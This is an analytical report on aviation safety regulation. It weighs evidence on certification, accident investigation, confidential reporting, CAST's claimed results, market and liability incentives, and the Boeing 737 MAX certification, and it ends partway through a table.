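Regulators therefore did little to invent terrain warnings but helped spread them, especially in 1974 and among small operators. The government contributed more to collision avoidance, but much of that contribution was research and development, which a government could fund without licensing anyone.

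### When certification slows safer equipment

Approval requirements can also delay new safety equipment. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft design usually needs further approval, often through a "supplemental type certificate". Much of the cost of an approval is fixed, so it adds more per aircraft when fewer aircraft use it. A $1 million approval adds $200 per aircraft for a fleet of 5,000, but $10,000 for a fleet of 100. Owners of old or uncommon aircraft therefore have the least incentive to upgrade.

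Wind-shear equipment on airliners is a documented example. Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind. In its most dangerous form, air rushes down from a storm and spreads out near the ground, so an aircraft flying through it first gains airspeed and then loses it sharply. Simple detectors warn the crew once this has begun, and flight guidance shows them how to escape. In 1988 the FAA required both on large airliners, along with training.

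Two years later, the FAA exempted older aircraft from the flight guidance requirement. The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) explains that the equipment was difficult and expensive to install in these aircraft, that they would need recertifying afterward, and that many had only five to ten years of service left. Honeywell, which made the equipment, argued that guidance would add only about $6,000 per aircraft, but the airlines had reported different costs. The FAA doesn't say how much of the cost came from recertification, so certification added to the burden but may not have been decisive.

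A mandate can also favour existing technology over better alternatives. Delta warned that requiring reactive wind-shear detectors might hold back predictive ones, which recognise wind shear before the aircraft flies into it. The FAA changed the rule to allow predictive systems once it had certified them, and relaxed the installation schedule.

These costs should affect small aircraft most, because their owners have less money and manufacturers sell fewer of each model. Congress accepted this complaint in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, which ordered the FAA to simplify certification for small aircraft. The old age of the American private fleet is also consistent with the complaint, but could have other causes. Oster and colleagues cite a study that attributes it to the cost of liability insurance, which raised the price of new aircraft and discouraged people from buying them.

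The FAA's 2000 mandate for terrain warning devices shows how a regulator can limit the problem. Parachuting companies told the FAA that the cost might push some of them back to older piston-engined aircraft and make their flying less safe. The FAA exempted parachute flights near their home airfields and allowed a simpler, cheaper device on most small aircraft.

No accident data show how many people die because certification delays new equipment in small aircraft. Amateur-built aircraft have a poor safety record, even though their builders can install new equipment without a type certificate. This is a reason to doubt that removing design approval altogether would save lives overall, but it is not evidence against a more limited change, such as faster or cheaper approval of individual safety devices.

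## Evidence on accident investigation and confidential reporting

Airlines and regulators adopted terrain warnings and collision avoidance largely because of what they learned from crashes. Aviation also has organisations whose job is to learn from accidents and near misses. Much of their work could continue without licences, so any safety gain from it shouldn't automatically be credited to licensing.

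### The learning loop

Learning from an event takes five steps. Someone reports or investigates it, analysts find a cause, and they recommend a fix. An airline, manufacturer or regulator then adopts the fix, and someone checks whether the problem has become less common.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a case that went through all five. Voluntary reports revealed that terrain warning systems sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to them. Analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, then developed two measures to reduce them. Reports of false alarms fell, though nobody knows whether this prevented a crash.

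The loop often stalls before the fix is adopted. The FAA took eight years to act on the NTSB's 2016 recommendation about safety management systems at small operators. Until then, the recommendation could help only the passengers of operators that followed it voluntarily.

### Independent investigation

Oster and colleagues call the information from accident investigations a critical part of making flying safer, but they don't estimate how many accidents it prevented. That would be hard to estimate because the NTSB investigates every American civil aviation accident, which leaves no comparison group.

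In *Divided by Design*, an undergraduate history thesis, Woolard (2026) makes the stronger claim that US airline safety could not have kept improving without the separation of investigation from regulation, which Congress began when it created the NTSB in 1967. An independent investigator can criticise the regulator's rules. Her statistical evidence is that the steepest falls in accident rates coincided with reforms of this kind.

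Savage's figures for large airlines partly fit this, since fatal accidents per departure fell about twice as fast in the 1970s as in the 1960s. But jets and air traffic control were also improving, and in the 1980s the rate stopped falling even though the NTSB was still operating. So independent investigation was not enough to keep accident rates falling, and timing alone can't show that it was necessary.

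Accident investigation also depends on having accidents to study. Just after the Second World War, US airlines had a major passenger accident every 16 days on average. By 2008, almost every accident was unique, according to *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt et al., 2008), an independent review of the FAA. In 2006, for example, a Comair crew in Kentucky tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The aircraft had no fault, but an unusual airport layout, construction work and human factors had combined in a way that may never recur. The review concluded that further progress would have to come from learning from events that could have led to accidents but didn't, which usually only the people involved know about.

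### NASA's reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects such accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces its history. The FAA launched its own programme in April 1975, partly in response to the crash of TWA Flight 514. It offered to waive disciplinary action, but most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they distrusted the agency. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over the reports.

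NASA's staff first screen each report. If it describes a crime or an accident, they forward it to the Justice Department or the NTSB with the reporter's name. Otherwise, an analyst may call the reporter for more detail. The analyst then removes everything that could identify anyone, ideally within 72 hours. NASA searches the anonymous reports for patterns and alerts the FAA to hazards.

One pilot reported that controllers near Las Vegas had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet at night. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of the problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

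At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA discipline. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this immunity in 1979. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. The chairman of the responsible House subcommittee replied that more than a quarter of the damage to enforcement came from the FAA's failure to check with NASA in time. The compromise that followed protected only the person who filed the report, who had to file within ten days and have no violation on record since the programme began in 1975. The FAA could still record a violation, but it would not impose a fine or suspend a licence. The protection still did not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

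The evidence that the confidential reporting system improves safety consists mostly of individual cases, testimony and counts of reports. The system received about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA. This suggests that people trust it, but not that flying became safer as a result. In 1979 an advisory committee judged that the system had real safety benefits, but conceded that it had not yet caused significant changes in aviation's organisations. The FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from it. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because the committee's chairman ran a trade association whose members benefited from the immunity, and the FAA wanted its enforcement powers back.

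### Reporting programmes at airlines

Airlines run their own programmes with the FAA. Under Aviation Safety Action Programs, employees report problems through their airline without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. Flight-data programmes analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, gives the example of analysts noticing that approaches to a runway are becoming too fast or poorly aligned. A third kind of programme lets the airline itself disclose violations and avoid a penalty if it fixes them. In 2008, 61 US airlines had programmes for pilots' reports, but only 20 routinely analysed flight data, according to Rosenkrans (2008).

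The FAA gives an example of what such reports can add. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway and reported it voluntarily. They said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled other crews.

It is tempting to judge these programmes by the number of reports they receive. Stimpson and colleagues warn against this, because the count combines two things:

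reports = problems × share of problems reported

An airline with 100 problems whose staff report 90 percent of them receives 90 reports, the same number as an airline with 300 problems whose staff report 30 percent. If the count rises, either safety has worsened or staff have become more willing to report, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Accident rates would be a better test, but few studies seem to compare airlines' accident rates before and after joining a reporting programme. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* reports a consensus among researchers that accident and incident rates reveal little about differences between individual carriers. Even a study of the whole US industry, at about two fatal accidents a year, would have only about 20 in the ten years before a programme and 20 in the ten years after. By the approximation used earlier for private pilots'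 medical certificates, such a study could reliably detect only a fall of about 59 percent or more, so a programme that prevented a quarter of fatal accidents would probably appear to have no effect.

It is also hard to measure whether airlines learn as much from competitors' accidents as from their own. United, for example, decided to adopt enhanced terrain warning after American's crash near Cali, but a single case can't show how often airlines learn this way.

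Voluntary disclosure can also make flying less safe if the regulator misuses it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on its Boeing 737s. The rules required the airline to ground 46 aircraft. The FAA inspector responsible accepted the disclosure and let Southwest keep flying them while it caught up on the inspections. The aircraft made 1,451 flights over nine days, and five of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. The voluntary disclosure programme also barred disclosures of repeat violations, but the inspector accepted this one even though Southwest had several earlier violations. The FAA later fined Southwest $10.2 million.

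Stimpson and colleagues examined this case and still recommended keeping the programmes, which they called vital. They based that judgement on interviews with several hundred people and on the argument that hidden problems are rarely found any other way. They did not measure the programmes' effect on accidents.

### CAST and the 83 percent

CAST is the best-known success claimed for this cooperative approach. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and government and industry formed CAST in 1997 to pursue it.

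Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The first team studied ten crashes into terrain. It reconstructed the chain of events in each, listed 106 possible measures and scored how effective each would be. A second team asked whether the measures were practical, including whether they could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. CAST's members then carried out the chosen measures voluntarily. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

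The FAA states that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The figure also appears in *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage*, NASA's account of CAST winning the 2008 Collier Trophy, an aviation award. That account draws on the nomination by the Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body. Both NASA and the trade body belonged to CAST, and the account doesn't show how the figure was calculated.

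Other figures for nearly the same period are lower. Matthews reports a 73 percent reduction by September 2007, but this is a modeled estimate. CAST's analysts estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of past accidents, then combined the estimates for the projects that members had carried out. The result depends on the projects working as well as the analysts expected.

The government based its official result on a count of accidents. The US Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, for fiscal year 2007, reports a 63 percent drop in fatal accidents and a missed target. The actual drop may have been smaller. The department's target rate was 0.010 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures. If that was 80 percent below the starting rate, the starting rate was about 0.050, and the actual rate of 0.022 was 56 percent lower. Arkansas Online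 (2007) reported a drop of about 65 percent, but it gave rates of one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures and later one in 4.5 million, which also imply a drop of about 56 percent.

Two changes probably explain much of the difference between these figures and 83 percent. The first is that CAST switched from counting fatal accidents to "fatality risk", which ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* defines in the same way as Barnett's death risk per flight. Accidents that nearly everyone on board survives barely affect this measure, so it can fall much faster than the number of fatal accidents. According to its *FY09 Portfolio of Goals*, the FAA also changed its own target in fiscal year 2008, from the fatal accident rate to deaths per 100 million people on board. It recorded 0.42 that year, against a target of 8.7.

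The other change is the end date. No passengers died in US airline accidents in 2007 or 2008, and there had been only four such years since 1958, according to UPI (2009). The Colgan Air crash followed in February 2009, so extending the calculation by two months would have given a worse result.

A longer period gives a fairer test. ICAO's overview and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) express the risk in full planeloads of deaths:

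| US airlines under Part 121 | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planeloads of deaths | 43.9 | 13.9 | |
| Per year | 3.1 | 0.6 | −81% |

The improvement was therefore real and lasting, but flying was already becoming safer before CAST existed. Stimpson and colleagues report that deaths per 100 million passengers fell from about 440 in the mid-to-late 1950s to 45 by the mid-1990s, or about 6 percent a year. At that rate, risk would have fallen by about 65 percent over the 17.5 years between the midpoints of the two periods in the table. The actual yearly toll was about 45 percent below that trend, and about 35 percent below the worldwide trend of a 7 percent decline a year. Accounting for growth in the number of flights would make both gaps somewhat larger.

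So US airlines became between a third and a half safer than they would have been on the old trend. Some of this improvement came from enhanced terrain warnings, newer aircraft, the 1997 commuter rule and luck rather than from CAST. But the comparison may understate what CAST and the other changes achieved, because the old trend might not have continued without them. Accidents per departure had hardly fallen since 1980, and progress on fatal accidents may also have been about to slow.

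The timing of the decline is also ambiguous. *Safer Skies*, by the pilots' union ALPA, lists ten fatal accidents between October 1997 and January 2003, or about 1.9 a year, down from 5.3 a year before. Most of that fall came too early for CAST to have caused it. CAST finished its first analysis in November 1998, and its analysis of loss of control, which accounted for 60 percent of the fatality risk, only in December 2000. The Department of Transportation's figures show a slower decline, from an average of 0.037 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures over the three years to 2001 to 0.017 over the three years to 2005. That fits CAST's timetable better. The two series probably cover different groups of operators.

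A return to normal after a few bad years explains little of the fall in the fatal accident rate after CAST formed. The starting rate of about 0.050 per 100,000 departures was close to the 0.053 in ICAO's figures for 1987–2000, which show 62 accidents with deaths on board in about 118 million departures. Deaths, however, were unusually high before CAST formed, averaging 266 a year in 1994–1996, so some fall in deaths was likely anyway.

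### Whether reporting depends on licensing

Reporting could owe part of its success to licensing. Immunity is worth having only if the FAA can otherwise suspend a pilot's licence or impose a fine. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a programme that initially offered immunity for reporting near misses between aircraft. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the programme closed. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank NASA forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. More recently, the FAA began sending pilots warning letters for deviations that it would once have ignored. According to Flying magazine, the pilots' union responded by advising members to report even the most minor deviations. In these cases, people reported partly to protect themselves.

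The opposing view is that reporting works because it is separate from enforcement. The best evidence is that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA began receiving them in 1976, even though the FAA had also offered to waive discipline under the 1975 programme. The main aviation organisations also backed NASA's programme, so its independence may not explain the whole increase. Further evidence is that people filed far more reports in the decades after the 1979 compromise, even though it narrowed the immunity considerably. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity. The writer in Flying worries that the new warning letters will destroy trust and bury useful reports under trivial ones.

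The two views are compatible. To file reports, people need to fear some punishment and trust the recipient not to impose it. That punishment could be dismissal or court-ordered damages rather than the loss of a licence. Controllers, who filed 44.5 percent of the reports in the early years of NASA's system, had jobs to lose as well as licences. A confidential system could therefore probably work in an unlicensed industry. However, all of this evidence concerns how many people report and doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevent.

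Licensing may matter more once analysts have found a problem. CAST's measures are voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified. If an airline hasn't, they can increase surveillance of it. The FAA can also revoke the operating certificate of an airline that refuses to comply with the law.

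## Evidence on market pressure and liability

Airlines and manufacturers have reasons to pay for safety even without licensing. A crash destroys an aircraft, brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and may drive away passengers and investors. If these costs are high enough, companies would take nearly as much care without a regulator, and licensing would account for little of their safety record.

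*Airlines are Safer than Ever* (Crandall and Winston, 2008) argues that airlines will always know more than the FAA about the condition of their own aircraft, and can change their practices long before the agency issues a rule. Careless companies also lose their customers. Air Florida closed after one of its aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in 1982, and ValuJet had to start again under a new name after a crash in the Everglades in 1996.

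They also cite Southwest, which had never had a passenger death and had the highest stock market value of any US airline. But passengers and investors couldn't react to Southwest's missed crack inspections until the case became public.

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's incentive as a formula. For a single flight:

expected cost = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

S is the probability that the flight avoids a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. To minimise its total cost, the airline spends on prevention until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected crash costs. If D is much lower than the harm a crash does to everyone, the airline spends too little. It would spend more only if passengers paid more to fly on a safer airline.

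### What a crash costs the company

Passengers avoid an airline after a crash, but not for long. Savage reports that Borenstein and Zimmerman, using US data from 1960 to 1985, found a temporary loss of demand equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, or about 1 percent of a year's. Wong and Yeh found a larger effect in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, about 22 percent a month for two and a half months, or roughly 5 percent of a year's traffic. Both estimates may be too low, because an airline may cut fares after a crash to keep its seats full.

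Demand for other Taiwanese airlines also fell temporarily by 5 percent. A careless airline therefore harms its competitors, which gives careful ones a reason to want common standards. This may partly explain why the American industry asked for licensing in the 1920s.

Economists who studied aircraft manufacturers' share prices found that a fatal crash cost the aircraft's manufacturer $21.3 million on average when it raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Lawsuits and regulation did not seem to explain the whole loss, so the market probably imposed some of it. Savage calls the long-term effect of crashes on airlines' share prices "seemingly limited", citing a study by Mitchell and Maloney and a review by Rose, among others.

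These losses are small compared with the harm. In his earlier study of deregulation, Savage used values of $1.5 million to $4 million per life, so 100 deaths would cost society $150 million to $400 million. The manufacturer's average loss would be 5 to 14 percent of that. An airline with $1 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $8 million to $13 million in sales by Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimate. The figures come from different years, but the losses would still be smaller than the harm if they were doubled to allow for inflation.

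Court awards come closer to the full cost of a passenger's death. *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports an insurer's estimates of the average liability award per passenger: $3.9 million in the United States, $1.5 million in Europe and Canada, $500,000 in Latin America and the Middle East, and $150,000 at the lowest. The American figure is close to the full cost as measured by Savage's higher value of life. Where awards are a tenth of that or less, liability gives airlines much less reason to prevent deaths.

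### What insurers demand

Insurers pay most of these awards, so an airline's incentive to improve safety depends on whether doing so lowers its premiums. Insurers adjust their prices for measures such as the share of the fleet with terrain warning and collision avoidance systems. But several insurers with different pricing methods share each policy, and competition among them also affects the price. An underwriter told Rosenkrans that this makes it "difficult or impossible" to calculate in advance how much a safety investment would save. However, airlines with bad claims records pay much higher premiums afterwards.

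The possible savings from insurance discounts are also modest. In a 2006 survey of 51 large airlines, insurance premiums came to about 1.5 percent of revenue, so a 20 percent discount would have saved an airline about 0.3 percent of revenue. Insurers can learn little about small airlines from past claims, because about 90 percent of small airlines have no loss in a given five-year period.

Insurers have more influence when they threaten to refuse cover. In the early 1960s many companies that flew their own jets would not train their pilots in simulators. After a series of accidents, insurers charged these companies very high premiums or turned them away. By 2007 a company flying turbine aircraft without simulator training was effectively uninsurable. Insurers have also persuaded many owners of jets designed for one pilot to fly with two.

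This works much like a private licence and is some of the best evidence that safety requirements can spread without a regulator. But the account comes from one industry veteran and includes no accident figures. The underwriter also said that his company refused some airlines on safety grounds, but that many found cover elsewhere and others flew with little or none. Airlines without enough cover can't meet the insurance requirements for flights to North America or Europe, so an insurer's refusal has force partly because of the law.

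### What passengers can see

Similar airlines in the same region usually have indistinguishable safety records, although in theory they should compete on safety. One could charge high fares for exceptional safety and another could offer cheaper, riskier flights, and both would make more money than if they competed only on price.

Savage's explanation is that passengers won't pay for small differences in safety because they can't see them. Even statisticians would struggle to detect such differences. Suppose two airlines each make a million flights a year, and one has a fatal accident every five years on average while the other has them twice as often. By the approximation used earlier for private pilots' medical certificates, telling the two apart reliably would take about 120 years.

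Other evidence is of limited use. Rhoades and Waguespack found no link between service complaints and safety problems at nine major US airlines, but did find one at 21 regional airlines. Airlines avoid advertising their safety, partly because doing so reminds customers that aircraft can crash.

Passengers can recognise a few "notorious" airlines and avoid them, so Savage doubts that every airline has cut its safety spending to the minimum, as would happen if passengers could not observe safety. Passengers may also demand a high general level of safety. In a study of 30 common risks, people dreaded commercial flying the most, much more than handguns or motorcycles.

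On this view, the market removes the worst airlines but gives the others little reason to improve. A minimum licensing standard does much the same, so the benefit of having both is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It is also hard to tell whether the market or licensing stopped ValuJet, which suspended its flights after reports of maintenance irregularities, amid a public dispute about the FAA's oversight.

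### Whether struggling airlines are less safe

An airline close to bankruptcy can save money immediately by cutting maintenance, and it may no longer exist by the time any resulting crash happens. If market pressure keeps airlines safe, that pressure should therefore weaken when they run short of money.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. In outline, her model was:

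expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Rose used the previous year's margin so that a fall in profit caused by an accident would not be mistaken for the accident's cause. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 percent lower to 1 percent higher. The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it isn't just that some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

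Other researchers got different answers. Oster and colleagues review studies by Golbe, by Dionne and colleagues, by Noronha and Singal, and by Madsen. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) updated Rose's work.

| Study | Airlines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golbe | US, before deregulation | No significant link |
| Rose | 35 US, 1957–1986 | Higher profits, fewer accidents, mainly at smaller airlines |
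| Dionne and colleagues | 120 Canadian, 1976–1987 | Higher profits, more accidents at smaller airlines |
| Noronha and Singal | Airlines with rated bonds | Better ratings, better safety |
| Raghavan and Rhoades | 30 US, 1980–2002 | Higher profits, fewer accidents, mainly at regional airlines |
| Madsen | 133 US, 1990–2007 | Most accidents close to profit targets |

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The average airline in Rose's data had 1.3 accidents a year, and earlier studies had much smaller samples. When she split her data into the years before and after deregulation, the standard errors doubled.

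Profit is also an ambiguous measure, because cutting maintenance raises it in the short run. Dionne and colleagues found that the smaller Canadian airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, which could explain why the more profitable ones looked less safe. They also found that airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe. Noronha and Singal used bond ratings partly to avoid the ambiguity of profit, but they couldn't show that weak finances caused the accidents.

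Madsen thinks the earlier studies conflict because they looked for a linear relationship between profitability and safety. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that in his data the risk of an accident fell as airlines moved away from their financial targets in either direction. An airline just short of its target can reach it by spending less on safety, and one just above its target can stay there the same way. An airline far from its target has less to gain from such cuts. Oster and colleagues object that Madsen doesn't show how airlines would make these cuts, since regulations and labour agreements fix much of their training and maintenance.

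Several of these studies found no significant link between profits and safety at the largest airlines. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the FAA supervises them more closely. Closer supervision would support the case for licensing, but her data can't separate the two explanations.

The effect of weak finances on safety seems to be small in any case. Savage estimated that airlines recently in bankruptcy made about 12 percent of large airlines' departures, and that their weaker finances led to 2.5 extra deaths a year.

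### When the FAA inspected less

The years after deregulation are a rough test of how airlines behave when the regulator is overstretched. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The total number of inspectors therefore fell only slightly, from about 240 to 220, but they had many more airlines to certify. The FAA admitted that its routine inspections "were mostly left undone".

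Savage reports nothing unusual in accident data from the period. This somewhat supports Crandall and Winston and suggests that a few years of weak inspection do little immediate damage. It doesn't show what would happen without licensing, because airlines still needed an operating certificate. The damage might also have come later. Savage suggests that airlines in financial trouble may have been relying on well-trained staff and well-kept aircraft from better years, and thinks it was lucky that none of the airlines about to close had a major fatal crash.

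Evidence from new airlines is mixed. New airlines in the early 1980s had safety records no worse than those of established airlines, but between 1991 and 1995 new jet airlines had 50 percent more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones. The new airlines all held certificates, so neither the FAA's checks nor market pressure had made them as safe as their older competitors. Savage warns that his comparison was quick and did not control for other differences.

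### The 1994 liability law

The best evidence suggests that removing manufacturers' liability made private flying safer. By the 1980s, accident victims were suing American manufacturers over small aircraft that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. About two thirds of the private fleet was already over that age.

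In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the age limit as a natural experiment. Manufacturers had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so the law couldn't change how well the aircraft were made. Any effect on accidents had to come from the behavior of owners and pilots, who could no longer recover damages from the manufacturer.

| Comparison | Change in an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident |
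|---|---|
| Over-18s against younger aircraft, before and after 1994 | −11.2% |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after 1994 | −11.6% |
| Aircraft aged 19 against aircraft aged 17 | about −15%, not statistically significant |
| The same test with an imaginary law in 1987 | slight rise, not statistically significant |

The imaginary law checks whether aircraft become safer at 18 years old for some other reason. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, quotes the figure in the published version of the study, a fall of 13.6 percent.

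Part of this fall came from less flying, because the study measures accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. Owners retired old aircraft sooner, and night flying, which had made up 13 percent of hours, fell by about two thirds. Pilots also filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often.

The law also left pilots and owners with more of the liability, which gave them a financial reason to take more care. This may help explain why losing the right to sue would make pilots more careful when they were already risking their lives.

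Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability may also have made private flying more dangerous by keeping old aircraft in use. Liability expenses rose almost ninefold between 1976 and 1986. Manufacturers raised their prices, and sales of new aircraft fell by 90 percent. Pilots kept flying old aircraft or built their own. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent in 1981–2000.

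That estimate is hard to reconcile with the known causes of accidents. If worn-out equipment explained the whole increase, the additional failures would make up 20 to 26 percent of all accidents, but equipment failure causes only about 8 percent of accidents in general aviation. Old aircraft may also have more accidents because they are harder to fly or lack useful instruments, or because their owners differ from people who buy new ones. The recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s probably reduced sales too, so liability may not explain all of the fleet's ageing.

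### Why private aircraft are a poor guide to airlines

Helland and Tabarrok chose to study private flying because its customers control much of the risk. In their model, the manufacturer and the owner split the cost of the damage from an accident. Each takes care in proportion to its share, so no split gives both the full incentive to prevent accidents. If the manufacturer pays for 80 percent of the damage, the owner has only a fifth of the full financial incentive to avoid it.

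Airline passengers can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, so making them bear the cost would weaken the airline's incentive to prevent one without making anyone else more careful. By the same reasoning that explains the 1994 result, ending liability for airlines should make flying more dangerous.

The 1994 law is also weak evidence about how liability affects new designs, because it covered aircraft that already existed. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits may design a safer aircraft. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* finds that, across products in general, liability sometimes prompts new safety measures, but unpredictable damage awards can keep safer new products off the market.

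### Deaths on the road

Making flying more expensive can also cost lives outside aviation. Savage's estimate that deregulation led to 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year covers only people who fly. He also estimated how many people it kept off the roads:

| Source of change | Change in yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
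| Less driving | −205 to −307 |

The last row comes from Bylow and Savage, who used data for 1965–1988. They found that deregulation cut fares by 8.6 percent and increased the number of flights by 6.7 percent, which reduced driving by 2.2 percent. Driving killed about 47 times as many people per passenger mile as flying. Bylow and Savage adjusted for the types of road involved and for people who fly tending to be safer drivers than average.

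This estimate could easily be wrong, since it uses 24 years of national data, and fuel prices and much else changed over that time. But even if it were ten times too high, less driving would still have saved 20 to 31 lives a year, more than were lost in the air because of deregulation.

The same effect works against safety rules that raise fares. If the shift from cars to aircraft came entirely from lower fares, each 1 percent increase in fares would cause 24 to 36 road deaths a year. About 110 passengers a year were dying in air crashes at the time, so a rule that raised fares by 1 percent would have had to prevent between a fifth and a third of those deaths to offset the added road deaths. The true threshold is lower, because more frequent flights also attracted some of the drivers. A rule with little safety benefit could therefore increase total deaths. The FAA could not identify any reduction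 in accidents from the 1,500-hour requirement, which may have increased total deaths if airlines passed its cost on to passengers.

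## What the Boeing 737 MAX case shows about certification

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The investigations describe in unusual detail how a certified design can be unsafe.

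### A new function in an old design

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the MAX's larger engines and their position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

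Boeing added MCAS largely to satisfy certification rules, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Without MCAS, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at those speeds.

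Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing type certificate. The FAA's "changed product rule" requires a manufacturer to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and the parts they affect, meet current standards, but it allows exceptions. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise simultaneous warnings, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Such systems have been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, and one might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The rule worked for individual changes, but it did not adequately address their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

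### How Boeing rated the hazard

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one of them. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS as "hazardous", the second most serious category, and such a failure may have a probability of at most one in 10 million (normally per flight hour). Boeing's safety assessment met this limit with a multiplication:

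probability of malfunction × probability of being in the relevant flight conditions ≤ 1 in 10 million

It put the second probability at one in 1,000, so the malfunction itself was allowed to be as likely as one in 10,000. For a fleet flying 300,000 hours a year, that raises the permitted rate of malfunctions from one every 33 years to 30 a year. JATR observed that this was not a standard industry approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights. Both crashes happened shortly after ordinary take-offs.

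Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. JATR found no studies that supported the figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

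### What the FAA knew

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Boeing unit responsible had about 1,500 people (called delegates below), and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially let the unit approve about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans. It handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept for itself.

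JATR did not object to delegation as such, which most regulators practise. But a regulator has to know enough to check the delegates' work, and the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as one of them, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose findings appear in Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The table combines the House committee's findings with those in Insurance Journal (2020):

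| | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot takes over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any delegate reported this |
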